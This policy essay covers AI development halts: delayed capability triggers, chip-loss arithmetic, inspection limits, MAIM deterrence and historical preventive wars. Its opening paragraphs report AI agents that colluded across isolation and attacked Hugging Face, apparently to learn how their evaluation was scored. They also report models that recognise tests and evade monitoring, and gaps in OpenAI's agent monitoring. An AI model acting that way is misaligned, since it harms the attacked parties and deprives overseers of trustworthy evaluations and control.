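Testing models promptly may not be enough either, because they increasingly recognise tests and are becoming harder to monitor (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it was, and evaluators may need longer to reach a conclusion they trust.

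### From knowledge to a response

An incident with a victim is easier to notice than a gradual change in the pace of research. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and METR published its investigation in August. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been in contact, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. People found out what had happened within weeks, but it took the attack itself to show them that agents could organise on this scale.

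OpenAI responded faster than the courts and paused part of its work. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published on October 22, 2026, describes gaps in the company's monitoring as of July 21, including training runs that nobody was monitoring when the testers began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Some of the gaps therefore took up to three months to close, even though the company knew about the attack and had strong reason to prevent another.

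California sued OpenAI on November 16, about four months after the break-in (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. The lawsuit does not restrict anything by itself, and a court could take much longer to order a remedy.

A government that already has the power to act can be much quicker. In June 2026, export controls led Anthropic to disable two models for all its customers. But that order restricted access to finished models, and an order to stop training would also have to reach work that outsiders cannot see.

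### What the delays mean for a trigger

The Epoch index gives a rough idea of how much progress a trigger has to allow for while people are measuring and deciding. The table compares the index's trend of 14 points a year with a pace twice as fast.

| Delay | Length | Rise at 14 points a year | Rise at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's work at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 3 points | 6 points |
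| From the July 15 models to METR's review | 16 weeks | 4 points | 9 points |
| From the start of the acceleration to METR's assessment | about 13 months | 15 points | 30 points |

At the current rate of progress, regulators who needed sixteen weeks to learn of a model's capability would have to set the trigger 4 points below the score at which danger begins. If progress became twice as fast, they would have to set it 9 points below. The trigger would have to be lower still if they also needed time to impose a limit. In practice nobody knows the dangerous score, so the table shows only the part of the safety margin needed to cover delay.

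Much of the delay is avoidable. A trigger could apply from the day a company's staff can first use a model, which is the date METR used, instead of the day of release. Evaluators could also work inside companies continuously. An eleven-week investigation can describe the period it covers well, but its findings may be out of date by the time the next one starts.

Uncertainty in the estimates is a reason to act before the central estimate reaches the threshold. METR estimated a speed-up of 2 and would not have been surprised by 3, so the true speed-up could be 50% higher than the estimate. A company that wanted to act before the true speed-up could exceed 2 would need to do so when its estimate reached about 1.3. Anthropic's private estimate in August was already far above 1.3.

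Such a trigger would often be wrong, because the same uncertainty applies in the other direction, so an estimate of 1.3 is compatible with no acceleration. The trigger should therefore start something easy to reverse, such as an outside assessment or a short pause, and an open-ended halt should require stronger evidence. Anthropic's decision to declare its threshold met on the basis of expected progress was a step toward this approach, though the filing came a day after it released Claude Fable 5.2.

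A rule could rely on an outside evaluator to decide whether a trigger has gone off, while the company's methods stay confidential. METR, for example, published its main conclusions without most of the evidence behind them. But Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could refuse individual requests. A company close to a limit would have a strong reason to refuse the most important requests, so the evaluator would need a legal right to the data.

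## Whether a halt would hold and what it could provoke

Stopping a rising side gains little if it can soon rebuild, so Levy wanted to know how long rebuilding would take. For AI, that time depends on what humans destroy or switch off. A developer can restore a deleted model from a copy within hours. Building a new data centre takes a year or more, and building a new factory for advanced chips takes longer. Knowledge of how to train models would survive in published papers and among thousands of researchers.

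Rapid growth also shortens the delay. By Epoch's estimate, computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, which has the same effect as tripling the number of chips. Together these make effective computing power grow about 7.8 times a year. If an attack removes a share f of the chips and of the factories that make them, and growth then continues at its old rate of g times a year, the delay in years is

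ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln g.

| Share of chips and factories lost | Delay if only computing capacity grows | Delay if methods improve too |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 months | 4 months |
| 90% | 2.4 years | 13 months |
| 99% | 4.8 years | 2.2 years |

Losing nine-tenths of the world's AI chips would set developers back by little more than a year. The delay would be shorter if the chip factories survived and longer if nobody could rebuild them. A one-time loss gains little time against exponential growth, so a halt has to keep restricting development for as long as it is meant to last.

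### Progress after a pause

A pause in large training runs does not by itself stop researchers from finding better methods or factories from making chips. After two years at these rates, developers would have about 61 times as much effective computing power as when they stopped. They might then reach that level in a single training run, whereas without a pause they would have reached it through a series of intermediate models, each of which would have given people a chance to notice new dangers.

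Writers on AI call this stored-up potential an overhang. If developers used all of it at once, the danger would arrive almost as early as without the pause, and the power shift would be sudden instead of gradual, which would make it more dangerous.

Supporters of a halt can reply that the overhang would be much smaller than this. Companies buy chips because they expect to use them, so a halt with no end date would cut their orders. Methods would also improve more slowly, because researchers need large experiments to find some of the better ones and the MIRI draft would restrict the research itself. If the stock of chips stopped growing and methods improved at a third of their old pace, developers would have only about twice the effective computing power after two years. Governments could also end a halt in stages, with time for tests in between. If each stage tripled the limit, four stages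 would cover even the full 61-fold increase.

Slower research would also make a halt last longer. The MIRI draft lets anyone own 16 chips without monitoring. It would take eight years at the present pace of research, or 24 years at a third of that pace, before 16 chips could train a model that takes 100,000 today.

The restriction on research is therefore the most valuable part of a long halt, but also the hardest to enforce. People can test many ideas on a few chips, and some on paper. The draft also lets companies keep running their existing models, which already help with AI research, so an effective ban would have to cover what people ask those models to do.

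### What inspectors could and could not see

Inspectors would find the largest violations most easily, because a site with 100,000 chips shows up in satellite images, power use and sales records, but they could miss small ones. The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and if training uses 40% of that, about 80 chips could exceed the limit within a year. Those chips would cost around $2.5 million, and they could run in an ordinary office building because they would use as much power as 80 homes. The resulting model would be far weaker than today's best, but runs of that size would become more dangerous each year as methods improved.

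A building full of chips also looks the same from outside whatever the chips are doing. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from Perry World House and RAND, that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Their reason is that civilian and military AI are almost identical and both are spreading through the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector who could tell them apart would also learn industrial and military secrets. Nuclear technology is easier to inspect without seeing much else, because it has a narrow range of uses and recognisable facilities.

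They would rather have the leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example by requiring it to run on distinct hardware. Companies would join to keep their access to government contracts and foreign markets.

The dead zone is a bigger obstacle to banning military AI than to halting all large training runs. Under a general halt, inspectors would have to count chips and check that nobody was using them for forbidden training, but they would not have to tell military from civilian work. They would still need access to sensitive sites.

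Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that verification means showing both that the AI systems a country admits to having obey the rules and that it has no others. Even an approved system may not stay within the rules, because anyone who has its weights, the numbers set during training, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Chips that enforce limits themselves would help, but they may be several years away.

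### How sure rivals need to be

A halt between rival states does not need perfect verification, and how much it needs depends on how dangerous the two governments think AI is. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. In the model, one country develops AGI first and gains more than the other.

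As an example with invented numbers, suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 4. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first, but a country that accelerates alone comes first 90% of the time. If the winner accelerated, its AGI also harms both countries. The table shows a country's expected payoff from each combination of choices, and how confident it must be that its rival is holding back before holding back is its better choice too.

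| Harm from a rushed AGI | Both hold back | It accelerates alone | It holds back alone | Both accelerate | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8.5 | 3.7 | 6 | never enough |
| 3 | 7 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 4 | 88% |
| 5 | 7 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 48% |

When the harm is 1, each country accelerates regardless of what the other does, and both end up with 6 instead of 7. When it is 3 or 5, neither wants to break a halt that the other is keeping, but each will still race if it expects the other to. Abraham and colleagues found the same pattern: once the perceived risks outweigh the advantage of being first, countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026) likewise finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that risks such as misuse and misalignment could create the conditions for cooperation.

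Governments that are badly frightened of AI could therefore accept inspections that mildly worried governments would find too weak. This supports Ord's view that a ban may become easier to negotiate as the danger becomes more visible.

Penalties can also make cheating less attractive. In the RAND collection, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, suggests tariffs, financial restrictions, visa bans and trade embargoes against states that break agreed safety standards. In extreme cases, a coalition of states could threaten to use force. Brundage distinguishes this from an ordinary preventive strike because the target would know which rule it had broken.

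### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States might also restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to monopolise superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, because they are in danger whether that state succeeds or loses control of its AI. The threat of sabotage deters states from trying. The sabotage could range from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres.

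In terms of window theory, MAIM enforces a limit through the declining side's motive to strike early. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares MAIM to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War and combines it with efforts to keep AI chips from spreading and to stay competitive.

Michael Mazarr of RAND sets out the main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so he does not find the threat credible. Covert sabotage would be easier but would probably do less damage, and the target could recover.

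Mazarr also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is more optimistic about China's ability to follow the technical progress of American AI projects, because those projects are unlikely to be secure enough to prevent it. But it adds that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that did not believe in the danger would have no reason to carry out the threat.

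Even with perfect intelligence about its rival's AI program, a government would have to decide how much progress justifies an attack. If it waited too long, the rival might gain a superintelligence capable of preventing the attack. Each side would therefore watch the other for any sign of a breakthrough, and Mazarr fears "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He thinks MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

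Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each invests in intelligence, resilience and its own AI. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small steps, so that no single moment would give one country complete dominance. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic is a reason to doubt that this process will be slow, but it could be fast and still consist of many small steps.

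### When a state would attack

MAIM argues that states would act against a threatening AI project. Burdette and Demelash (2025) try to work out how likely this is in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Clark (2025) quotes the four variables in their framework in *Import AI 430*.

The first variable is how much leaders expect AGI to shift power. They have the strongest motive to attack if they believe it will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country to get there to stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that falls behind has time to catch up.

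The effectiveness of an attack on AI development depends largely on how soon the target could rebuild. Spreading AI development across many well-protected data centres would make an attack less likely to work. Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

Leaders must also weigh the harm an attack could bring them, including retaliation and the risk of a wider war. Finally, their decision depends partly on whether they think conflict is inevitable. They might fear an invasion or, as in Fearon's theory, extortionate demands once the rival is stronger.

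Burdette and Demelash apply the framework to three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One likely reason is that a state that already has AGI can expect a more effective attack and weaker retaliation. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

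If they are right, the late pause that Bostrom prefers would also give the leading country a motive to attack its rivals, because those rivals could catch up while it stopped to make its system safer. A joint halt before anyone has AGI avoids this problem.

Fearon, whose model of the commitment problem underlies much of this debate, thinks leaders should worry less about a rival getting AGI first. In his chapter of the RAND collection, he argues that a country with AGI would still be vulnerable to nuclear retaliation unless it had either a first strike that destroyed all its enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could test beforehand. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop someone from smuggling a bomb into a city.

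North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons deter much stronger countries from invading. Fearon expects they would deter a country with AGI too. A nuclear power that came second in AI would therefore lose much less security than its economic decline might suggest, so it would have less reason to attack. He is more worried that AGI will help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons, a danger the United States and China both have reason to limit.

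Fearon's argument is about states that use AI, and he says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by pursuing their own aims. His argument therefore removes one reason for attacking a rival's AI project, but it does not answer MIRI's case for a halt, because nuclear retaliation would not protect humans from an AI that nobody controls.

Leaders may also attack because of mistaken beliefs about AGI. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends more on what leaders expect of AGI than on what it can actually do. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. Clark writes that telling governments how powerful AI may become could therefore make an attack more likely, but that withholding this information is hard to defend.

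The numerical example suggests that warnings that the winner will dominate the world make a halt harder to keep. With a harm of 5, countries could keep a halt when coming first was worth 10. If they came to believe it was worth 20, accelerating alone would bring 13.9 and holding back together only 12, so the halt would collapse. Warnings that nobody can control superintelligence, on the other hand, make a halt easier to keep.

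It is also unclear whether slowing AI down would calm rivals. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period in which states misjudge each other's progress, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage replies in effect that speed is itself the danger, because competitors neglect safety and security. A halt would reduce both problems if it included inspections, but would otherwise prolong the uncertainty that Kreps fears.

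Even if China fell behind, Mueller thinks it might not attack. It might prefer to let the United States make the breakthroughs, then copy them and use them better. To discourage an attack, a government can protect its AI, threaten retaliation or offer reassurance, but these methods can conflict. For example, a country that makes its data centres hard to destroy can't also reassure its rivals by leaving those centres vulnerable. Mueller thinks large wars will remain the easiest attacks to deter, and that small or covert attacks will be harder because the victim may not know who was responsible.

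### Promising not to dominate

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This is the commitment problem again, made harder because American intentions may change. New leaders take office, and power can alter the aims of those who hold it.

Many ordinary signals of good faith fail here. An immediate concession doesn't prove that a government is serious, because an aggressive government would gladly make the same concession to keep its rivals from attacking until it could dominate them. Public promises work better in principle, because breaking them damages a country's reputation. But American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country powerful enough to dominate the world might care little about its reputation abroad.

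A promise is more credible if the side making it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. In the two-year example at the start, the rising side could not be trusted to hand over 0.4 of the second prize when it needed to give only 0.2. If it had given a third party a deposit worth more than the 0.2 difference, to be forfeited if it broke its promise, both sides could have avoided the war.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could put many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control. The United States could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. This might not deter an attack, because dominance might be worth far more to the United States than the chips it would agree to put there, and a country with powerful AI might take the chips back by force.

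They also consider weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and a mechanism that would automatically disable important American assets if the United States struck first. Both would need sensors that neither side could fool. More practical steps include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more control over the use of force.

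Patell and Guest think these measures would probably not be enough if rivals were certain both that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to crush them. But real governments would be unsure of both, so a modest increase in trust might keep them from attacking. The promise might also need to last only until the rivals caught up. Such restraint could make a race between states less likely to end in war, but it would not make the AI itself safer.

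### How much delay force buys

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the best evidence of what happens when states use force to stop a technology. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. People often call the attack a success because Iraq never rebuilt the reactor or acquired a nuclear weapon.

*Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that the attack on Osirak led Iraq to begin a secret nuclear weapons programme, but also forced it to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Dan Reiter, another political scientist, reports that Iraq's nuclear effort grew from about 400 scientists to about 7,000. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a weapon a decade after the attack. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections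 that followed ended the programme.

The attack therefore delayed one route to a bomb while making Iraq more determined to find another. Nobody can know how quickly Iraq would have moved if Israel had left the reactor alone, so it is unclear whether the attack slowed Iraq's progress toward a bomb overall or sped it up.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), a statistical study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examines cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do either if they had already fought the other country, if it was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. All three conditions arguably apply to the United States with China as the target, so the low probability of war that Burdette and Demelash estimate depends heavily on how much harm the United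 States would suffer from attacking. The study does not estimate how much time states gained by attacking.

The strikes on Iran show how hard it is to measure a delay, even soon afterwards. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's early estimate was that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

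On February 28, 2026, about eight months after the first campaign, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. How much further that war set back Iran's nuclear program is uncertain for the same reason. Satellites can show which buildings bombs have destroyed, but not how much material Iran has hidden or what its engineers still know.

These cases suggest that force typically delays a programme by months or a few years, and that it can drive the programme into hiding and inspectors out of the country. Force would probably delay AI less, because developers can copy a model, unlike enriched uranium. It would also be more dangerous, because the United States and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iraq and Iran did not have.

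Chip supply is the main exception. Iraq could switch to another way of making bomb material, but a country that cannot make or buy advanced chips has no good substitute for them. The most important suppliers are in Taiwan and the Netherlands, so governments can restrict sales without a military strike. Such controls can gain more time than a strike, and governments can lift them if the danger proves smaller than feared. The controls also give the excluded country a reason to build its own supply chain, though that would be slow.

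## Why declining sides in history acted too early or too late

Some declining sides overestimated their decline, while others forecast it correctly but misjudged what they could achieve by acting or by waiting. The clearest examples are mostly from the twentieth century, because governments then left detailed records of what they expected and why.

### Germany, Japan and the United States act

In 1914, German leaders saw that a new programme would enlarge Russia's peacetime army by about 40% by 1917, and that new railways would let Russia mobilise almost as fast as Germany. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn east, which could work only while Russia was slow to mobilise. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, argued during the July crisis that Germany would never again have such a good chance.

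The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, saw a smaller opportunity. In Van Evera's account, he thought Germany's advantage was too slight to justify starting a war with Russia and its allies, but large enough to justify risking one to subdue Serbia. Some Germans also treated the crisis as a test of Russia's intentions. They reasoned that if Russia fought now, it would have fought later anyway, so Germany would lose nothing by finding out. But a country may fight to protect a friend without planning to attack anyone later, so the test could start a war that would otherwise never have happened.

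Russia really was growing stronger, but Van Evera judges in retrospect that Germany's window of opportunity was not real. According to an article from the History News Network, one reason Germany lost the war is that a country that attacks first convinces others that it is dangerous, and they join forces against it. Germany may also have had less to fear from waiting than its generals believed, because defence was strong. In August 1914, for example, a smaller German army destroyed a Russian one at Tannenberg.

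Japan's leaders had better grounds in 1941 for thinking that time was against them, based on counts of warships and oil. Japan had begun a naval build-up in 1937 and the United States responded in earnest only in 1940, so Japan's lead in the Pacific would disappear between 1942 and 1944. The war in Europe had left British, French and Dutch colonies in Asia almost undefended. In July 1941 the United States stopped selling Japan oil, and Japan's stocks would last two years at most. Japan caused part of this decline itself, since the embargo was a response to its occupation of southern Indochina.

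Planners also wanted to attack in winter, when the Soviet Union could not easily strike from the north, so they had only months to decide. The hurry made their decision worse. In early September the Liaison Conference, where ministers met the military chiefs, gave itself until October 10 to choose between war and peace. It was still debating on October 23, when the army chief of staff opposed further analysis, saying "We can't devote four or five days to study". Van Evera finds no sign that these meetings seriously discussed whether Japan could win, although the United States had about ten times Japan's industrial power.

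Japan also faced the commitment problem. General Hideki Tojo feared that the United States would use any agreement to gain strength and then attack. In mid-October, Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoye thought a compromise was possible, but Tojo objected that it would take too long to arrange.

Japan's leaders forecast their country's decline largely correctly but misjudged what a war could achieve. Van Evera concludes that Japan's window of opportunity was large, but not large enough to make an attack worthwhile. He adds that if Japan and the United States had avoided war until the spring of 1942, they might never have fought. Japan's plan assumed that Germany would win in Europe, which looked doubtful by then, so waiting a few more months would have given Japan's leaders the information they most needed.

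The United States acted against Iraq in 2003 on a forecast that was wrong from the start. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb between 2007 and 2009, or within a year if it obtained fissile material abroad. Inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, so analysts relied on defectors, satellite pictures and attempted purchases, such as aluminium tubes that most agencies, but not the State Department's analysts, thought were for enriching uranium.

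Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By early March 2003 they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States invaded that month anyway. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991, so there was no closing window for stopping it. Even under the main American forecast, the inspectors had about four years to finish their work. The war killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

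Van Evera counts Japan's attack on Russia in 1904, Israel's on Egypt in 1967 and the American-led war against Iraq in 1991 as successful preventive wars. But he also lists ten windows that were imaginary or too small to be worth using, including those of 1914 and 1941.

### Britain, France and the United States wait

Britain and France had their best chance to stop Nazi Germany before the best evidence of Hitler's aims appeared. According to Van Evera's figures, together they outspent Germany on arms by about six to one in 1930 and two to one in 1933. Germany overtook their combined spending in 1935 and was spending twice as much as the two together by 1937. While Germany was weak, Hitler gave speeches about its longing for peace. He became openly threatening only once it was strong.

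Levy notes that France most feared the growth of the German army, while Britain was preoccupied with the threat from the air. In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a border region that Germany had promised by treaty to keep free of soldiers, and neither country used force. According to Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, British leaders understood the Nazi menace and did not expect concessions to prevent a war. They believed that the balance had already shifted against them by 1936, and that British rearmament would shift it back by the end of the decade. If they were right, the window had closed before the Rhineland crisis, which people now remember as the great missed chance. There had been a real military opportunity earlier, from 1933 to 1935.

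From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, but it had just nine in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union. In July 1949 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. An American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the test within days, but the forecast had been wrong by almost four years.

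American leaders still had far more bombs than the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, and some considered using them before the gap closed. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations required starting a war at the most favourable moment, but he did not start one. The window was real, because the United States did later lose its superiority, but the disaster that some officials expected to follow never came. Luck may have helped, since the two countries came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

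President Kennedy was especially worried about China getting the bomb. In July 1963 his envoy in Moscow tried and failed to interest the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in joint action to prevent it. A State Department study the next year concluded that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the balance of power, and that an attack might miss important sites and delay the program by only a few years. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against attacking.

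China tested its first atomic bomb on October 16, 1964. American analysts had thought the test would probably come after the end of the year. They were watching a plant that they believed made plutonium, but the bomb used uranium from another site, so an attack on the plant might have missed the real source. Less than eight years later, President Nixon visited Beijing to win China's help against the Soviet Union. The United States may have had a real window to prevent a Chinese bomb, but it turned out not to need it.

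Britain around 1900 had no hope of stopping the rise of the United States. The American economy was already larger than Britain's, and naval leaders understood that the United States could build the larger fleet whenever it chose to pay for one. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, wrote in 1902 that intervening in the Civil War forty years earlier had been Britain's chance to keep American power manageable, and that a country does not get such a chance twice. Britain instead accepted arbitration over a border dispute in Venezuela, let the United States build and fortify a canal in Central America alone, and brought warships home to face Germany. It lost its naval lead, but the United States fought on its side in both world wars.

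The table compares what each declining side expected with what happened.

| Declining side | What it watched | What it expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Russian troops and railways | Russia too strong to fight by 1917 | Unknown, because Germany went to war |
| Japan, 1941 | Oil stocks and warships | American fleet far ahead by 1944 | Correct |
| United States, 2003 | Defectors' reports and suspicious purchases | Iraqi bomb in 2007–2009 | Iraq had no nuclear programme |
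| Britain, 1936 | German aircraft | Balance restored by about 1940 | Britain's air defences held, but France fell |
| United States, 1949 | Soviet industry and uranium supply | Soviet bomb in mid-1953 | Test in August 1949 |
| United States, 1964 | A suspected plutonium plant | Chinese test probably after 1964 | Test in October 1964 |
| Britain, about 1900 | American wealth and shipbuilding | American fleet as large as Britain's if the US chose | Equal fleets by treaty in 1922 |

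The governments that waited were not better forecasters. Japan made one of the most accurate predictions in the table, but it had staked everything on one plan and suffered one of the worst defeats. The United States was badly wrong about the Soviet bomb and came to little harm, because it had a way to live with a stronger Soviet Union.

### How Van Evera scored his tests

Van Evera tests whether leaders behave as window theory predicts, even when no war follows. He lists seven effects of windows, including preventive attack, bullying diplomacy, distrust of agreements and hurried talks. If the theory is right, these effects should be more common in states that face large windows, and should become stronger in each state as its window opens. Leaders should also give the power shift as their reason, and officials who see a larger window should favour tougher policies. By his count, Japan in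 1940–1941 and Germany in 1933–1945 each fit three of these four predictions, and the United States in 1950–1954 fit all four.

The American case is the most revealing because it did not end in war. Alarmed by the Soviet bomb and the Korean War, the United States raised defence spending from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954. Officials were cautious while they thought the country was weak. In February 1951, for example, the secretary of state opposed a general advance into North Korea because the United States was not ready to risk a wider war. From 1952, when officials thought the country was strong, they planned to fight for Berlin and to attack the Chinese mainland if China intervened in Indochina. Soviet policy became more cautious over the same period.

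Van Evera admits that the theory's main prediction still failed, because the United States did not launch a preventive war. He explains that American leaders expected to fall only to equality with the Soviet Union, not below it. Soviet policy had softened after Stalin's death, war looked very destructive, and allies would have disapproved. He concludes that a window of this kind can lead a state to risk war but not to start one.

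For Germany, Van Evera compares window theory and Hitler's ideology as explanations. Hitler's writings called for conquest in the east, and both explanations predict his attack on the Soviet Union. But Van Evera thinks only window theory predicts the wars against France, Britain and the United States, which Hitler justified by pointing to advantages that would soon disappear. Ideology better explains the murder of Europe's Jews. The comparison may favor window theory too much, because a leader set on conquering the east for ideological reasons might also attack France first to protect his rear.

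Hitler's speeches are also doubtful evidence of why he wanted to fight. Van Evera notes that Hitler used talk of closing windows to persuade sceptical generals, who had plotted against war in 1938, so the speeches may show only what he thought would persuade them.

Van Evera chose these cases partly because they were well documented and, for Germany and Japan, because the windows were very large. They are good evidence that a large window changes what leaders say and do, but he did not compare them with a broad sample of states that faced windows and did nothing, so they cannot show how often declining states fight.

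### Why declining sides wait

A declining side can reasonably wait if it expects to recover. Ripsman and Levy's account of Britain in the 1930s is the leading example, but waiting helps only if a side uses the time better than its rival. By Van Evera's figures, Germany spent about 50% more on arms between March 1933 and March 1939 than Britain and France combined, though the two allies were catching up by 1939 and had more industry. The strategy worked for Britain, where the sea gave protection and the radar stations and modern fighters built in those years saved the country in 1940. It failed for France, which shared a land border with Germany and had already been conquered.

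The United States used delay more successfully in 1950–1951. It avoided provoking a war while it was weak, and it more than tripled its military spending within four years. Both cases suggest asking a government that wants to wait what it will do with the time and whether its rival will gain more from the delay.

The political scientist David Edelstein offers a less flattering explanation for delay in *Over the Horizon* (2017). He argues that leaders with short time horizons prefer the immediate gains of cooperating with a rising state and put off dealing with a distant and uncertain danger. This fits Britain's friendliness towards the United States around 1900, which freed the British navy to deal with nearer rivals. If Ripsman and Levy are right that British leaders in the 1930s were planning for a war several years away, it fits that decade less well. Salisbury's letter also shows that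 a leader can see a long decline clearly and still find nothing useful to do about it.

Leaders may look far ahead and still wait because they themselves would bear the consequences of acting. Levy quotes the nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought politicians were normally unwilling to gamble everything now for a speculative gain much later. The historian Niall Ferguson argues that British leaders in the 1930s could not reconcile defending both the country and its empire with balanced budgets and domestic politics. He judges their compromise even worse than British policy before 1914. These pressures help explain why Britain did not attack and why it rearmed slowly, though the slow rearmament is harder to defend.

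Doubts about legitimacy can also hold a government back. Scott Silverstone of West Point argues, in an essay published alongside Levy's, that British leaders rejected force in 1936 partly because they feared that even a successful attack might leave an unstable peace that Germans and others thought unjust. Levy finds this argument important but wants more evidence for it. Silverstone later extended it in a book. According to a review in The American Conservative, the book challenges the popular belief that an early attack on Germany would have prevented the Second World War.

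This restraint can disappear when people are frightened. Carnegie Council's *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (2003) calls the American debate over Iraq the first time any democracy had so openly discussed and approved a preventive war. Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* reports research on that debate, including a November 2003 national survey, that found no general democratic norm against preventive war in the United States. Brodie wrote decades earlier that Americans would support really bold action only out of great anger or great fright. The attacks of September 11, 2001 produced both, although Iraq was not responsible for them.

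Another, simpler explanation for the last three cases of waiting is that the declining side had something else to rely on. The United States could deter the Soviet Union and China by threatening retaliation, and Britain could give the Americans what they wanted without endangering itself. France in the 1930s had no such alternative. Its fortifications did not cover the whole frontier, and it depended on an ally that had barely begun to rearm.

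### Why declining sides rush

The simplest explanation for acting too early is that leaders exaggerated their own side's decline. This fits Iraq best. It fits Germany in 1914 only partly, because Russia's army was growing, but German leaders wrongly assumed that a stronger Russia would leave Germany helpless. It does not explain Japan's attack, because Japanese leaders were right that American shipyards would outbuild their own.

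Expecting an easy victory can be just as dangerous, because leaders compare the future with what they think war now would bring. In 1914, German leaders hoped that Britain would stay out of the fighting. Van Evera's course notes list the American invasion of Iraq as a case of overconfidence about relative power, and Japan in 1941 as a case of overconfidence about relative will, since Japan expected the Americans to have little willingness to fight a long war. All three attackers overrated their chances in some way, whether or not they were right about their decline. Anyone trying to predict whether a state will make this mistake should examine its war plan at least as carefully as its forecasts.

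Levy cites Japan in 1941 as a good example of the tendency to take greater risks when facing losses. He adds that people discount future gains more than future losses, which makes a future decline feel more urgent. Tojo warned in November 1941 that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it did nothing. He was measuring that decline from an empire Japan had largely seized in the previous decade. Had he measured from Japan's position in 1930, withdrawing from China in exchange for oil would have looked much more bearable than a war with the United States.

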